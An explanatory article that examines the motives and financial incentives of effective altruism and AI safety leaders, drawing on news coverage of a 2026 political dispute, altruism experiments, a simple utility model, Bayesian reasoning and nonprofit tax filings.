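# Are the leaders of effective altruism and AI safety organisations selfless? How to assess their motives and incentives

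## Who these leaders are and why their motives are disputed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then acts on the answer. Its followers give to charity and choose careers by the good they expect to do, and a growing number work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, funder or company whose stated purpose includes preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The two groups share many people and a lot of money, but much EA money buys mosquito nets and vaccines, and some prominent people in AI safety reject the EA label.

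The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument for effective altruism (EA) in 1972. He argued that anyone who passes a drowning child should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and that because distance makes no moral difference, people in rich countries should also give up comforts to save lives far away. According to the news agency AFP, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*, and MacAskill and Ord founded the centre that year. The centre keeps no register of affiliated organisations, and EA has no single leader.

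Effective altruists came to focus on AI largely through longtermism, which *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes as the belief that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. If AI could wipe out humanity, it could also prevent future generations from existing, so even a small cut in that risk looks enormously valuable. Rationalism, a related online movement that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spread the same worry since the 2000s. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists then took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do both great good and great harm.

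### Motive, incentive and conflict of interest

Suppose a dentist tells a patient that a tooth needs a crown, and will earn several hundred dollars by fitting it. The fee is an incentive, meaning a gain or loss in money, status or power that would result from a person's choice, whether or not it influences them. The dentist's motive is what he or she wants for its own sake when giving the advice, which might be the patient's health or the money, and is quite likely some of both. Because the patient relies on the dentist's judgement, the fee also creates a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest could bias a judgement made on others' behalf, whether or not it does.

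Outsiders have to infer the motives of the leaders of EA and AI safety organisations from their conduct, just as a patient can look up a dentist's fee but has to infer the dentist's motive from, for instance, how often the dentist sends people home with nothing to pay. Judging the leaders is harder because their incentives vary a good deal from one kind of organisation to the next.

### Nonprofits, funders and companies

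The head of a nonprofit draws a salary and owns no share of the organisation, but can gain a better reputation, more staff and a larger budget. Zachary Robinson has run the Centre for Effective Altruism since 2024, after serving as chief of staff at effective altruism's largest funder. Sjir Hoeijmakers heads Giving What We Can, and Hassenfeld runs GiveWell. MacAskill, Ord and Singer are the movement's best-known thinkers. In AI safety, Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Centre for Effective Altruism states that EA funding and organising helped to establish or support all three nonprofits. Their leaders therefore have an incentive to keep donors convinced that AI risk is urgent, however sincerely they believe it themselves.

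Funders made their fortunes elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main financiers of Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* also lists Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, among the movement's donors. Giving leaves them poorer, unless they also own shares in AI companies. They gain influence and esteem in return, and the people best placed to criticise them often depend on their grants.

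The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic invoked safety from the start. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, founded that company with several colleagues. The incentive is much larger at these companies because founders and staff can hold equity, an ownership share whose value rises and falls with the company's. Their leaders can become extremely rich by building the technology they call dangerous, and can also gain a say in how the rest of the world uses it.

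People dispute whether the Amodeis are EA leaders. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with the term. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this hard to believe, citing Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and a guest post that Dario Amodei wrote for GiveWell in 2010 about where to donate $10,000. The question cannot be settled because EA has no membership list, but it hardly matters for judging the Amodeis' motives, since they face the same incentives with or without the label.

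### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post was viewed more than 100 million times. Days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a slowdown too.

The Trump administration answered by attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the president called the danger a hoax. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked groups that push for regulation. A Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House also wrote a memo that circulated there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and report in *Trump allies open new front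 on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser named both Amodeis and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families".

Much of this criticism is that fears about AI are exaggerated, which can be judged from evidence about AI without considering any leader's character. Trump also questioned people's motives. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that those who warn of AI destroying the world work for others who do not have America's interests at heart. He did not say who those others were. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made a more substantial charge, reported in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). He compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because, he argued, both conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. In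 an editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, The Economist praised the movement's charitable roots and its forecasts of AI progress, but had a related worry that many Silicon Valley EAs regard themselves as the only safe hands for AI.

These critics also have incentives. Nolan and Forlini describe an administration that fears losing ground to China and worries that a slowdown would sink the stock market. One Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that EA beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company. A conflict of interest does not make any of them wrong, and the same applies to the people they criticise.

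Other critics focus more on wealth than on AI policy. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November made many of its staff rich on paper, and several writers objected within days. Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Fortune, 5 December) that a promise to give away billions does not excuse reckless greed today, and that Anthropic sold shares with a prospectus that warned at length of existential risk. She also spends much of the column objecting that EAs took credit for methods that development economists had built. She may well be right, but the origin of those methods is little evidence of EAs' motives for using them.

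The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a similar charge, that EA comes close to a "moral permission structure" for opulence, though it grants that this is not true of everyone involved. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The background to all of these criticisms is the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until he was convicted of fraud.

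The philosopher Kathleen Stock explains how such a thing could happen without anybody lying. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) writes that when acts are judged by their benefit to the world, people can often convince themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good. This is usually called motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests while believing one is being impartial. The Centre for Effective Altruism says in its own principles that all humans struggle with this.

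An older criticism is that EA has not been candid about its priorities. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing EA's online spaces and analysed 4,836 texts from them. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she concludes that the movement emphasised global poverty to the public and new recruits, while its core members cared most about AI and other threats to human survival. She quotes MacAskill writing approvingly in 2012 that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animals and often come round to existential risk. However, her sources were public, and she says the agenda lay "hidden in plain sight", which makes deliberate concealment harder to argue. In the movement's defence, the Centre for Effective Altruism reports that more than 60% of grant dollars from EA-associated organisations between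 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development, and Robinson says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that this field still gets much more than AI. Both accounts could be true, because core members could care most about existential risk even if most of the money went to global health and development.

Defenders point first to charitable giving. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Singer rejects what he calls "bad faith attacks" on people who donate more than a tenth of their income and who took up AI safety before ChatGPT existed. In the Associated Press' *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* (2026), he reports giving away between 30% and 50% of his income in some years. Donors have given over $2.6 billion to organisations and grants that GiveWell recommended.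 About $1.4 billion of that went to its current top charities, where GiveWell expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, in the year to January 2026 GiveWell raised $616 million, directed $427 million to programmes, and expected those programmes to save about 86,000 lives. The figures for lives are GiveWell's own estimates, though it publishes the research behind its recommendations.

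The critics' strongest argument is that leaders who believe humanity's survival depends on who builds AI have a ready-made reason to become rich and powerful by building it, and that sincerely believing this makes the reason harder to doubt. Defenders can answer that many of these leaders gave away money and worked on AI risk when it was unfashionable, for years before either brought them fortune or fame, and that their donations have saved lives.

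The cases for and against these leaders' selflessness are mostly about different people. The generosity of the more than 35,000 donors who gave through GiveWell last year is not evidence about the founders of an AI company, and a founder's billion-dollar holding is not evidence about the head of a malaria charity. The dispute is tractable only if we assess each leader separately.

### Why an outsider might care, and why some say not to

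A malaria charity can tell donors how many nets arrived, but an AI safety nonprofit cannot count the catastrophes that didn't happen, so its donors have to trust the judgement of whoever spends the money. When someone takes a job at an AI company, their work will support decisions that its leaders have yet to make, under pressures that may not exist yet.

Motives matter in a narrower way when judging warnings about AI. If slower development would badly hurt Anthropic, then Dario Amodei's call for it is some evidence that he believes what he says. If new rules would mainly hamper his rivals, the call is weak evidence of that. Neither possibility settles whether AI is dangerous, because a self-interested person can be right. Motives are probably least useful to a legislator, since a law must also bind whoever runs these companies next.

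One respectable view is that leaders' motives don't matter, only their results. EA grew partly out of this view. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP that charity evaluators used to look at overheads and executive pay, whereas GiveWell and others wanted to ask how much good an organisation was doing. A bed net protects a child just as well if the donor wanted applause. Some people hostile to the movement also focus on results. *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), a partisan column in HotAir, argues that good intentions do not always bring good results, and quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar's remark that good judgement matters more than moral ambition. According to an editorial in The Economist, for example, EAs helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the danger would be in control, but they have probably sped up AI development by adding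 competitors.

This view seems right when results can be counted, and a donor choosing between two malaria charities can ignore their directors' motives. But the most important results in AI haven't happened yet. Until they do, a leader's motives are one of the few clues to what that leader will do, so they matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes.

To judge a particular leader, readers first need to decide what "selfless" would mean and what evidence could distinguish a selfless leader from a self-serving one. They can then look at what the leader earns, has given up and has promised to give away. They can also trace who funds whom and who is related to whom, since a funder or a spouse can bring in an interest that salary figures don't show, and consider status, including the wish to be the one who saves everybody. Next, they can compare private records, which court cases have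 opened for Bankman-Fried and OpenAI's founders, with what the same people told the public. They can then study choices in which the mission conflicted with the leader's own interests. Last, they can ask what would hold the leader to the mission if the leader no longer had good motives.

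## What "selfless" would mean and what counts as evidence

Calling a leader selfless can mean any of three things. The strongest claim, and the strict sense of the word, is that the leader has no self-interested motives. In the ordinary sense, a selfless leader cares enough about the good of others to make real personal sacrifices for it. The word can also mean that money, status and power do not distort the leader's judgement about what would help.

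People arguing about EA and AI safety leaders often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Showing that a founder enjoys fame doesn't show that the founder cares about nobody else, since many surgeons enjoy admiration and still get up at 3 a.m. for a patient. Generous people can also be badly wrong about whether to build a more powerful AI model, so a defender who shows that a founder gave away a fortune hasn't shown that outsiders can trust the founder on that decision.

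Each claim needs its own evidence. A single email showing vanity would refute strict selflessness, but establishing it is practically impossible, because no outsider can rule out every selfish motive. Strict selflessness is also probably false of everyone who has ever run an organisation, so refuting it tells us little about a particular leader. The best evidence for selflessness in the ordinary sense is a leader's sacrifices: what they gave up, whether they knew at the time how much they were giving up, and whether they got it back in some other form.

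Assessing whether a leader's judgement is impartial requires a record of their predictions and decisions. Suppose a nonprofit's director has published forecasts of AI progress for ten years. If the director underestimated progress about as often as they overestimated it, the need to keep donors worried probably didn't distort the forecasts much. If nearly all the errors helped fundraising, that need may well have distorted them.

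Self-interest can bias even a sincere person's judgement. A founder might believe the world is safest if careful people build powerful AI first, and be willing to give up every share in the company if that reduced the danger. But slowing down would threaten the founder's wealth, friendships and reputation, and whenever colleagues ask whether the company should do it, the founder always finds good arguments against it. Those arguments may be right, but the founder's sincerity is no evidence that they are, because people can sincerely believe conclusions they reached through motivated reasoning.

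Introspection doesn't help much either. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people think others are more prone to bias than they are, partly because they trust their own introspection more. A leader who finds no greedy thoughts will tend to conclude that they are unbiased. So a leader can honestly report having examined their motives, but that report can still be nearly worthless as evidence of impartiality.

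It is useful to ask what a leader avoided finding out. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, describes an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues that let people avoid learning how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists preferred not to know, and then chose selfishly. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company might avoid commissioning a study that could delay a launch.

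### Whether altruism exists at all

Psychological egoism is the theory that everything people do is ultimately for their own benefit. If it is true, no leader is selfless in the strict sense, and sacrifices only show that the leader has unusual preferences.

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) distinguishes egoism from altruism by a person's ultimate goal. An egoist helps another person as a means to benefit himself, while an altruist's goal is the other person's welfare. One popular argument for egoism holds that people always act selfishly because they always do what they most want to do. That doesn't follow, because what they most want may be for a stranger's child to live.

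A better argument goes back to the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville, who held that we would rescue a baby about to fall into a fire because watching it fall would hurt us. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains the modern version, in which empathy is distressing and we help others to relieve our own distress by removing its cause. The benefit to the victim is a side effect.

The psychologist Daniel Batson saw that the two theories lead to different predictions when there is an easier way to stop the distress than helping. In an experiment that he and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine was acting. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the experimenters described Elaine's values and interests as either similar to the student's own or different. They also told half the students that they could leave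 after two rounds of shocks, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten. Then they asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

If people help in order to relieve their own distress, those who can simply leave should help less. This was true of students who had little in common with Elaine, of whom 64% offered to swap places with her when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 18% when they could leave. But among students who resembled her, 82% offered when they would have had to keep watching and 91% when they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so the exact percentages mean little, but In-Mind reports a consistent pattern across more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic.

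An egoist can reply that a student who feels for Elaine will keep thinking about her after leaving the room, and that helping is the only way to stop this. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this reply by varying whether people expected to keep remembering the person in need, and their results again favoured altruism. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), who were critics of Batson, acknowledged that his group had produced evidence against other egoistic explanations, namely the desire to avoid social disapproval, guilt and shame.

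Cialdini and colleagues objected that when people take another's perspective, they begin to see part of themselves in that person, so helping is no longer clearly selfless. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants rated their concern for a character called Kayla on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.25 when Kayla was a student, 5.42 when she was a child, 5.22 when she was a dog and 4.84 when she was a puppy. If concern depended on resemblance to oneself, the student should have scored highest. This doesn't rule out the objection, because resembling someone is not quite the same as seeing part of yourself in them, but it is hard to explain why people would see more of themselves in a dog than in a student.

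The experiments make it likely that people sometimes help others for the others' sake, but they cannot show that any particular leader does. They also tested brief sympathy for a single visible victim, whereas people in EA and AI safety often say that arguments about distant or future people moved them. The experiments don't show whether people moved by an argument are more steadfast than people moved by sympathy, or whether they care more about the argument than about the people it concerns.

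### Warm glow

The economist James Andreoni took a middle position in papers from 1989 and 1990, proposing that donors care about what their money achieves but also get a private satisfaction from giving it, which he called a "warm glow". He wrote a donor's utility as U(x, G, g), where x is the donor's own consumption, G is the total everyone gives to the cause, and g is the donor's own gift. A pure altruist cares about G but not separately about g. If the government taxed such a donor $100 and gave it to the same charity, the donor would cut his own gift by $100, because the charity would still have as much as before. Andreoni argued that actual donors cut back by much less, and that warm glow explains why.

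The way people give fits such a mixture. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) put annual US donations at about $500 billion, or 2% of GDP. They also report that most donations don't go to the most effective charities, although experts estimate that these do at least 100 times as much good as the average charity. They conclude that a thoroughly cynical theory couldn't explain how much people give, and a thoroughly idealistic one couldn't explain how little their donations achieve. Warm glow would account for both if giving feels much the same whether the gift saves one life or a hundred.

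Effective altruists insist on measuring results, which is some evidence that they care about G. It doesn't settle whether they pass this test, because a person can also enjoy being a donor who checks the numbers, and people within EA admire such donors.

Warm glow rules out selflessness only in the strict sense, since a woman who gives away half her salary and feels wonderful about it has still given up the money. The distinction does suggest asking how a leader reacts when somebody else solves the problem. A leader who mainly wants to be the one who solves it will find reasons to dismiss the rival's solution, instead of being delighted as someone who mainly wants the problem solved should be.

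### What a choice can reveal

Bénabou and Tirole's paper, published in 2006, combines these motives in one model. People in it care to varying degrees about the public good and about money, and they also want others to see them as generous and not greedy. Observers see the deed but have to guess at the mixture behind it. A stripped-down version is enough for judging leaders:

U = aG + mM + sS

Here G is the good that the leader expects a choice to do, M is the money it brings the leader, and S is the status. Each is measured against the leader's best alternative, so a negative M means the choice costs the leader money. The weights a, m and s are how much the leader cares about G, M and S, and none is negative. The leader makes the choice if U is positive. Outsiders can often estimate G, M and S, but they want to know a.

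Suppose first that G, M and S are all positive, as when someone founds an AI safety company that does good and makes its founder rich and famous. Every term in the sum is then zero or more, so U is positive for any leader who cares about at least one of the three. A leader who cares only about doing good would make the same choice as one who cares only about money or status. Because the choice is equally likely whatever the leader's motives, it is no evidence about them, however much good the company does. For the same reason, the founder's wealth is not proof of greed.

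Now suppose the choice costs the leader an amount of money L but brings fame, like a large public donation. The leader makes the choice only if aG + sS is greater than mL, which means m must be less than (aG + sS)/L. That limits how much the leader can care about money compared with everything else, so the donation is evidence against greed. But the condition can hold even when a is zero, as long as sS is greater than mL, so a person indifferent to the beneficiaries would also give if they valued the fame more than the money.

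The value of a must be above zero only when the leader makes a choice that loses them both money and status. If D is the status lost, the condition becomes aG > mL + sD. The right-hand side cannot be negative, so aG must be positive, which means the leader must care about the good to some extent. This is the clearest form of conflict test, in which the leader has to choose between the mission and their own interests.

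The table applies the formula to three imaginary leaders, with invented weights. A positive number means that the leader makes the choice.

| Choice | Altruist (a = 1, m = 0.5, s = 0.5) | Money-lover (a = 0, m = 1, s = 0.2) | Fame-seeker (a = 0, m = 0.5, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does good, pays well, wins fame (G = 10, M = 4, S = 6) | 15 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Does good, costs money, wins fame (G = 10, M = −4, S = 6) | 11 | −2.8 | 4 |
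| Does good, costs money and fame (G = 10, M = −4, S = −6) | 5 | −5.2 | −8 |

Status is harder to measure than money because it depends on the opinion of the people the leader wants to impress. An AI researcher who is ridiculed for a speech on television may be admired for it by friends who fear AI. Group norms also matter. Bénabou and Tirole show that what observers can infer from a deed depends on what everyone else does. Pledging a tenth of one's income is weaker evidence of selflessness in a group where nearly everyone does it, because a person may pledge simply to avoid looking stingy.

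Bénabou and Tirole also cite evidence that reputation affects behaviour. When Switzerland introduced postal voting, voting became easier, but it became harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and it fell in small communities. Anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, though people admire them most. Payment can also damage the reputation a good deed earns. Schoolchildren who collected for charity brought in less when their pay depended on results. A leader may therefore take no salary in order to protect the reputation of the work, and accepting a salary doesn't show that a leader is motivated by money.

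Good motives don't guarantee good judgement, because G in the model is the good that the leader *expects*. Suppose a new product would do slight harm, a true value of −2, but the prospect of a fortune leads its developer to estimate G at +3. The larger the developer's a, the more eagerly they will press ahead. Evidence about a leader's weights, however strong, cannot rule out this error.

### Adding up the evidence

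Most evidence about a leader is informative but not decisive, so it helps to have a way of combining it. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. We update by starting with the odds that the claim is true and multiplying them by the ratio for each new piece of evidence.

The following numbers are illustrative. The starting odds that a certain leader is selfless in the ordinary sense are even, or 1 to 1.

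- The leader says in public that the mission comes before personal gain. Perhaps 90% of selfless leaders would say so, but so would 80% of the others, because it costs nothing. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125.
- The leader pledges to give away most of a fortune but can back out. If 60% of selfless leaders would do this and 30% of the others, the ratio is 2.
- The leader completes a very large gift. If 30% of selfless leaders would do this and only 5% of the others, the ratio is 6.

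The odds are now 1.125 × 2 × 6 = 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 13.5/14.5, or about 93%.

That figure is too high if the pledge merely announced the same gift. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each item adds new evidence, but an earlier announcement adds none once we know that the leader gave the money. Counting the gift once gives odds of 1.125 × 6 = 6.75 to 1, or a probability of about 87%. It is easy to double-count evidence about public figures, because one act of generosity can produce a pledge, an interview, a magazine profile and an award.

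The answer also depends heavily on how many self-interested people would have made the same gift. If the gift makes its donor famous, perhaps 15% of the leaders who are not selfless would make it. That lowers the gift's ratio from 6 to 2 and the final probability to about 69%. A sceptical reader who starts with odds of 4 to 1 against the claim ends at about 63%, even with the original ratio of 6.

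A lack of evidence that a leader is selfless should count against them too, though often less than critics suppose. On the numbers above, 70% of selfless leaders and 95% of the others would make no very large gift. The ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, so the absence of such a gift lowers a 50% probability that a leader is selfless to around 42%. A selfless leader might have no fortune to give, or might have good reasons to wait. Breaking a definite promise to give would be much stronger evidence against selflessness, because fewer selfless leaders would do it.

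Nobody knows the true ratios for any real leader, so a precise figure such as "87% selfless" would be unjustified. The arithmetic still helps people see where they disagree. Two readers who reach opposite verdicts on the same donation may agree about how a selfless person would act and differ only on how many selfish people would pay that much for the publicity.

### How observers misjudge motives

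Estimating these ratios requires fair judgment, but psychologists have found that people judge do-gooders too harshly in some situations and too kindly in others.

Much of the harshness appears when a good deed also benefits the person who does it. In *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, others at a coffee shop. Participants rated the man less moral for volunteering at the shelter (4.75 on a nine-point scale) than at the coffee shop (5.62). The gap nearly disappeared among those who read both stories, who rated him 5.11 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop and recognised that the shelter work did more good.

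This reaction can cost charities money. In a second experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a fundraiser who took a share of the proceeds but could bring in more than a cheaper rival. Those who imagined running a charity were willing to forgo an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring him, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation. Newman and Cain also describe the real case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charity over nine years but collapsed after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

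Newman and Cain's explanation is that a mixed deed makes people think of a purer one. Their participants rated a shop owner who wanted good publicity at 5.70 if he got it by giving millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the millions on advertising. When the experimenters pointed out that the donor could have bought advertising instead and the advertiser could have donated, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the donor and 5.49 for the advertiser.

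The finding has held up well. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the shop-owner and fundraiser experiments, with plans registered in advance and 501 participants chosen to resemble the US population. The donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, a much bigger gap than in the original, and the reminder again reversed the gap. Participants also rated the donor as more deceptive than the advertiser (5.06 against 3.36).

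That last result may explain the rest. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who have given something up to earn them, and punish anyone who seems to get them without doing so. Its six experiments involved 4,732 adults. In a repeat of the volunteering story with 798 of them, the shelter volunteer again scored lower than the coffee-shop volunteer, 4.63 to 5.33. When the man told the woman beforehand that he was only there to date her, the scores were 5.07 and 5.09. In another experiment, the owner of a drug company planned to make $7 million from a medicine. She scored 7.45 if she had no charitable plan. If she also planned to give the medicine free to poor people, she scored 6.32 when she stressed this to investors and kept quiet about the profit, and 7.99 when she was open about both.

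These results suggest that a rich founder who talks of saving humanity will attract more anger than one who talks only of profit, even if they otherwise behave identically. Some of the reaction to Anthropic's newly wealthy staff is probably of this kind, but that does not make it unreasonable. If Hafenbrädl is right, people are objecting to someone claiming more credit than they have earned, and it is fair to ask whether a particular leader has done so. However, this objection does not measure how much good the leader wanted to do.

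People also expect others to be more self-serving than they are. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad joint results, and to predict how others would divide it. On average, participants predicted more bias than others showed. A husband might expect his wife to claim most of the credit for a tidy house and deny most of the blame for an argument, and then find her fairer than that. Even spouses, who have years of evidence about each other, made this kind of error, so strangers judging a chief executive from headlines should be wary of it.

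People can resent moral seriousness even when no money is involved. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to put the difference at 2.89 points. The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

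To test whether the expected reproach caused the dislike, Minson and Monin randomly varied the order of the questions for another 255 students. Those who first considered how vegetarians would judge them gave vegetarians an average negativity score of 3.79 out of 7, compared with 3.62 for those who rated vegetarians first. The effect is small, but the groups differed only in the order of the questions. The students who considered vegetarians' judgement first were also, if anything, slightly less supportive of eating meat, so people can resent a messenger even when they are partly persuaded.

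EA seems especially likely to provoke this reaction. Singer's drowning child argument implies that nearly everyone in a rich country is doing something badly wrong, and a person who gives away a third of their income can make friends who don't feel judged, even without mentioning it. Some people would dislike the movement's leaders even if the leaders' motives were entirely selfless.

Good causes also make their leaders look good. In a review of earlier research, Hafenbrädl notes that people who help others tend to gain trust, liking and status. One of his own experiments, with 401 people at a European business school, suggests that people judge helpers generously when they don't know the motive. Participants read about deeds such as donating blood or paying for malaria nets. They rated a helper whose motive wasn't given as considerably more moral than one who helped in order to feel good,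 although in real life many of the helpers with no stated motive would have felt good too. They rated helpers who wanted praise or status lowest, below people who had only bought a book or gone for a hike.

The halo and the taint therefore probably fall on different leaders. A nonprofit director on a modest salary shows little sign of personal gain, so observers may assume a pure motive and overlook the director's influence and standing. The founder of an AI company has a visible fortune, so observers may overlook any good the founder intended. Newman and Cain's reminders suggest that observers can correct for this by comparing what a leader did with the more selfish thing he or she could easily have done, provided they also compare it with the more generous one. It also helps to ask what likelihood ratio the same act would deserve if a leader one dislikes or admires had done it.

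## What leaders earn, give up and promise to give away

Money is the easiest of a leader's interests to check, because tax returns and stock market filings put much of it on the public record. An outsider can work through four steps:

1. Find everything the leader receives: salary, equity, and benefits in kind such as housing or travel.
2. Estimate what the same person could earn elsewhere. A salary of $300,000 is a raise for some people and a large sacrifice for others.
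3. Separate the money a leader has given from the money he or she has promised.
4. For each promise, find out whether anyone could enforce it.

### Reading a nonprofit's tax return

Most sizeable US nonprofits must file a public return called Form 990 every year. It lists revenue, spending and top salaries. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, puts the returns online and extracts the main figures.

Part I of Form 990 is a one-page summary. There, GiveWell's *Clear Fund 2024 tax return Form 990* (the Clear Fund is GiveWell's legal name) reports revenue of $269.5 million, grants of $163.1 million, and $13.1 million in pay and benefits for 96 employees, or about $136,000 each. Part VII names the officers, the board and the best-paid staff, and gives three figures for each: pay from the organisation, pay from related organisations, and other compensation such as health insurance. The second figure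 matters because a director who takes nothing from one nonprofit may draw a salary from a related one. Schedule J breaks down the larger pay packages and covers perks such as first-class travel. Schedule L covers loans, grants and business deals involving insiders or their relatives.

The returns come out slowly. GiveWell's accountant signed the one for 2024 on 29 January 2026.

GiveWell paid Hassenfeld, its chief executive, $424,805 in 2024 plus $38,590 in other compensation, according to ProPublica's *The Clear Fund*. Board members received nothing. Lucidodata's *The Clear Fund*, a page from a company that sells pay comparisons, places his pay in the top 10% for chief executives of similar nonprofits in California and his package at 0.3% of GiveWell's spending, against a sector median of 15%. The comparison with spending understates his relative pay because most of GiveWell's spending is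 grants to other charities. Without those grants, his package is about 2.3% of spending.

Hassenfeld's pay has also risen a good deal. ProPublica lists it as $100,000 in 2013, when GiveWell's revenue was $6.6 million. His pay has since quadrupled, while revenue has grown about forty-fold. Whether he has benefited unduly from that growth depends on whether one thinks a bigger organisation needs a better-paid head. He does not set his own pay. GiveWell's *Resolutions for Board Vote* has the board voting on a base salary of $293,000 with Hassenfeld out of the room. GiveWell's *Review of Compensation* (2007) compared its founders' pay with that of directors at other nonprofits, who earned a median of $68,000 to $74,000. Independent votes and pay comparisons are the usual safeguards, though a friendly board can still be generous.

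The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, is much smaller, with revenue of $10.2 million. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists pay of $321,000 for the executive director, $213,000 for a policy lead and $192,000 for a research engineer. The page also lists the center's total expenses as zero, which cannot be right, so figures from commercial databases are worth checking against the original tax return.

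ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR, which tests AI models, had $13.6 million in revenue and spent $8.2 million in 2024. Executive pay was $1.12 million, or 13.6% of spending. That total covers all of METR's executives, so it would be a mistake to attribute it all to Barnes or divide it by a guessed number of people. Part VII of the tax filing shows how many people shared it.

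A strict critic could compare these salaries with the number of lives the same money could save. By GiveWell's own estimates, the grants it made or recommended in 2024 save about one life per $5,000, so Hassenfeld's $463,000 package for that year would save roughly 90. Anyone who accepts Singer's argument about the drowning child should find that uncomfortable. A defender could reply that a worse-paid and less able chief executive could easily misdirect far more than $463,000 of a budget this size. That may be true, but any well-paid executive, selfless or not, would be expected to make the same argument. A Form 990 also doesn't show how much of a salary the leader gives away.

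### Benefits in kind

Some benefits don't appear in pay figures. In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided the money. Critics objected that a movement that asked people to give up luxuries for the poor had bought itself a stately home.

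Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had championed the purchase, defended it as a venue for workshops and conferences, which are expensive to hold in hired rooms around Oxford. He also argued that the real cost would be far below the price because a house keeps much of its value. Effective Ventures put the house on the market in 2024 and later sold it.

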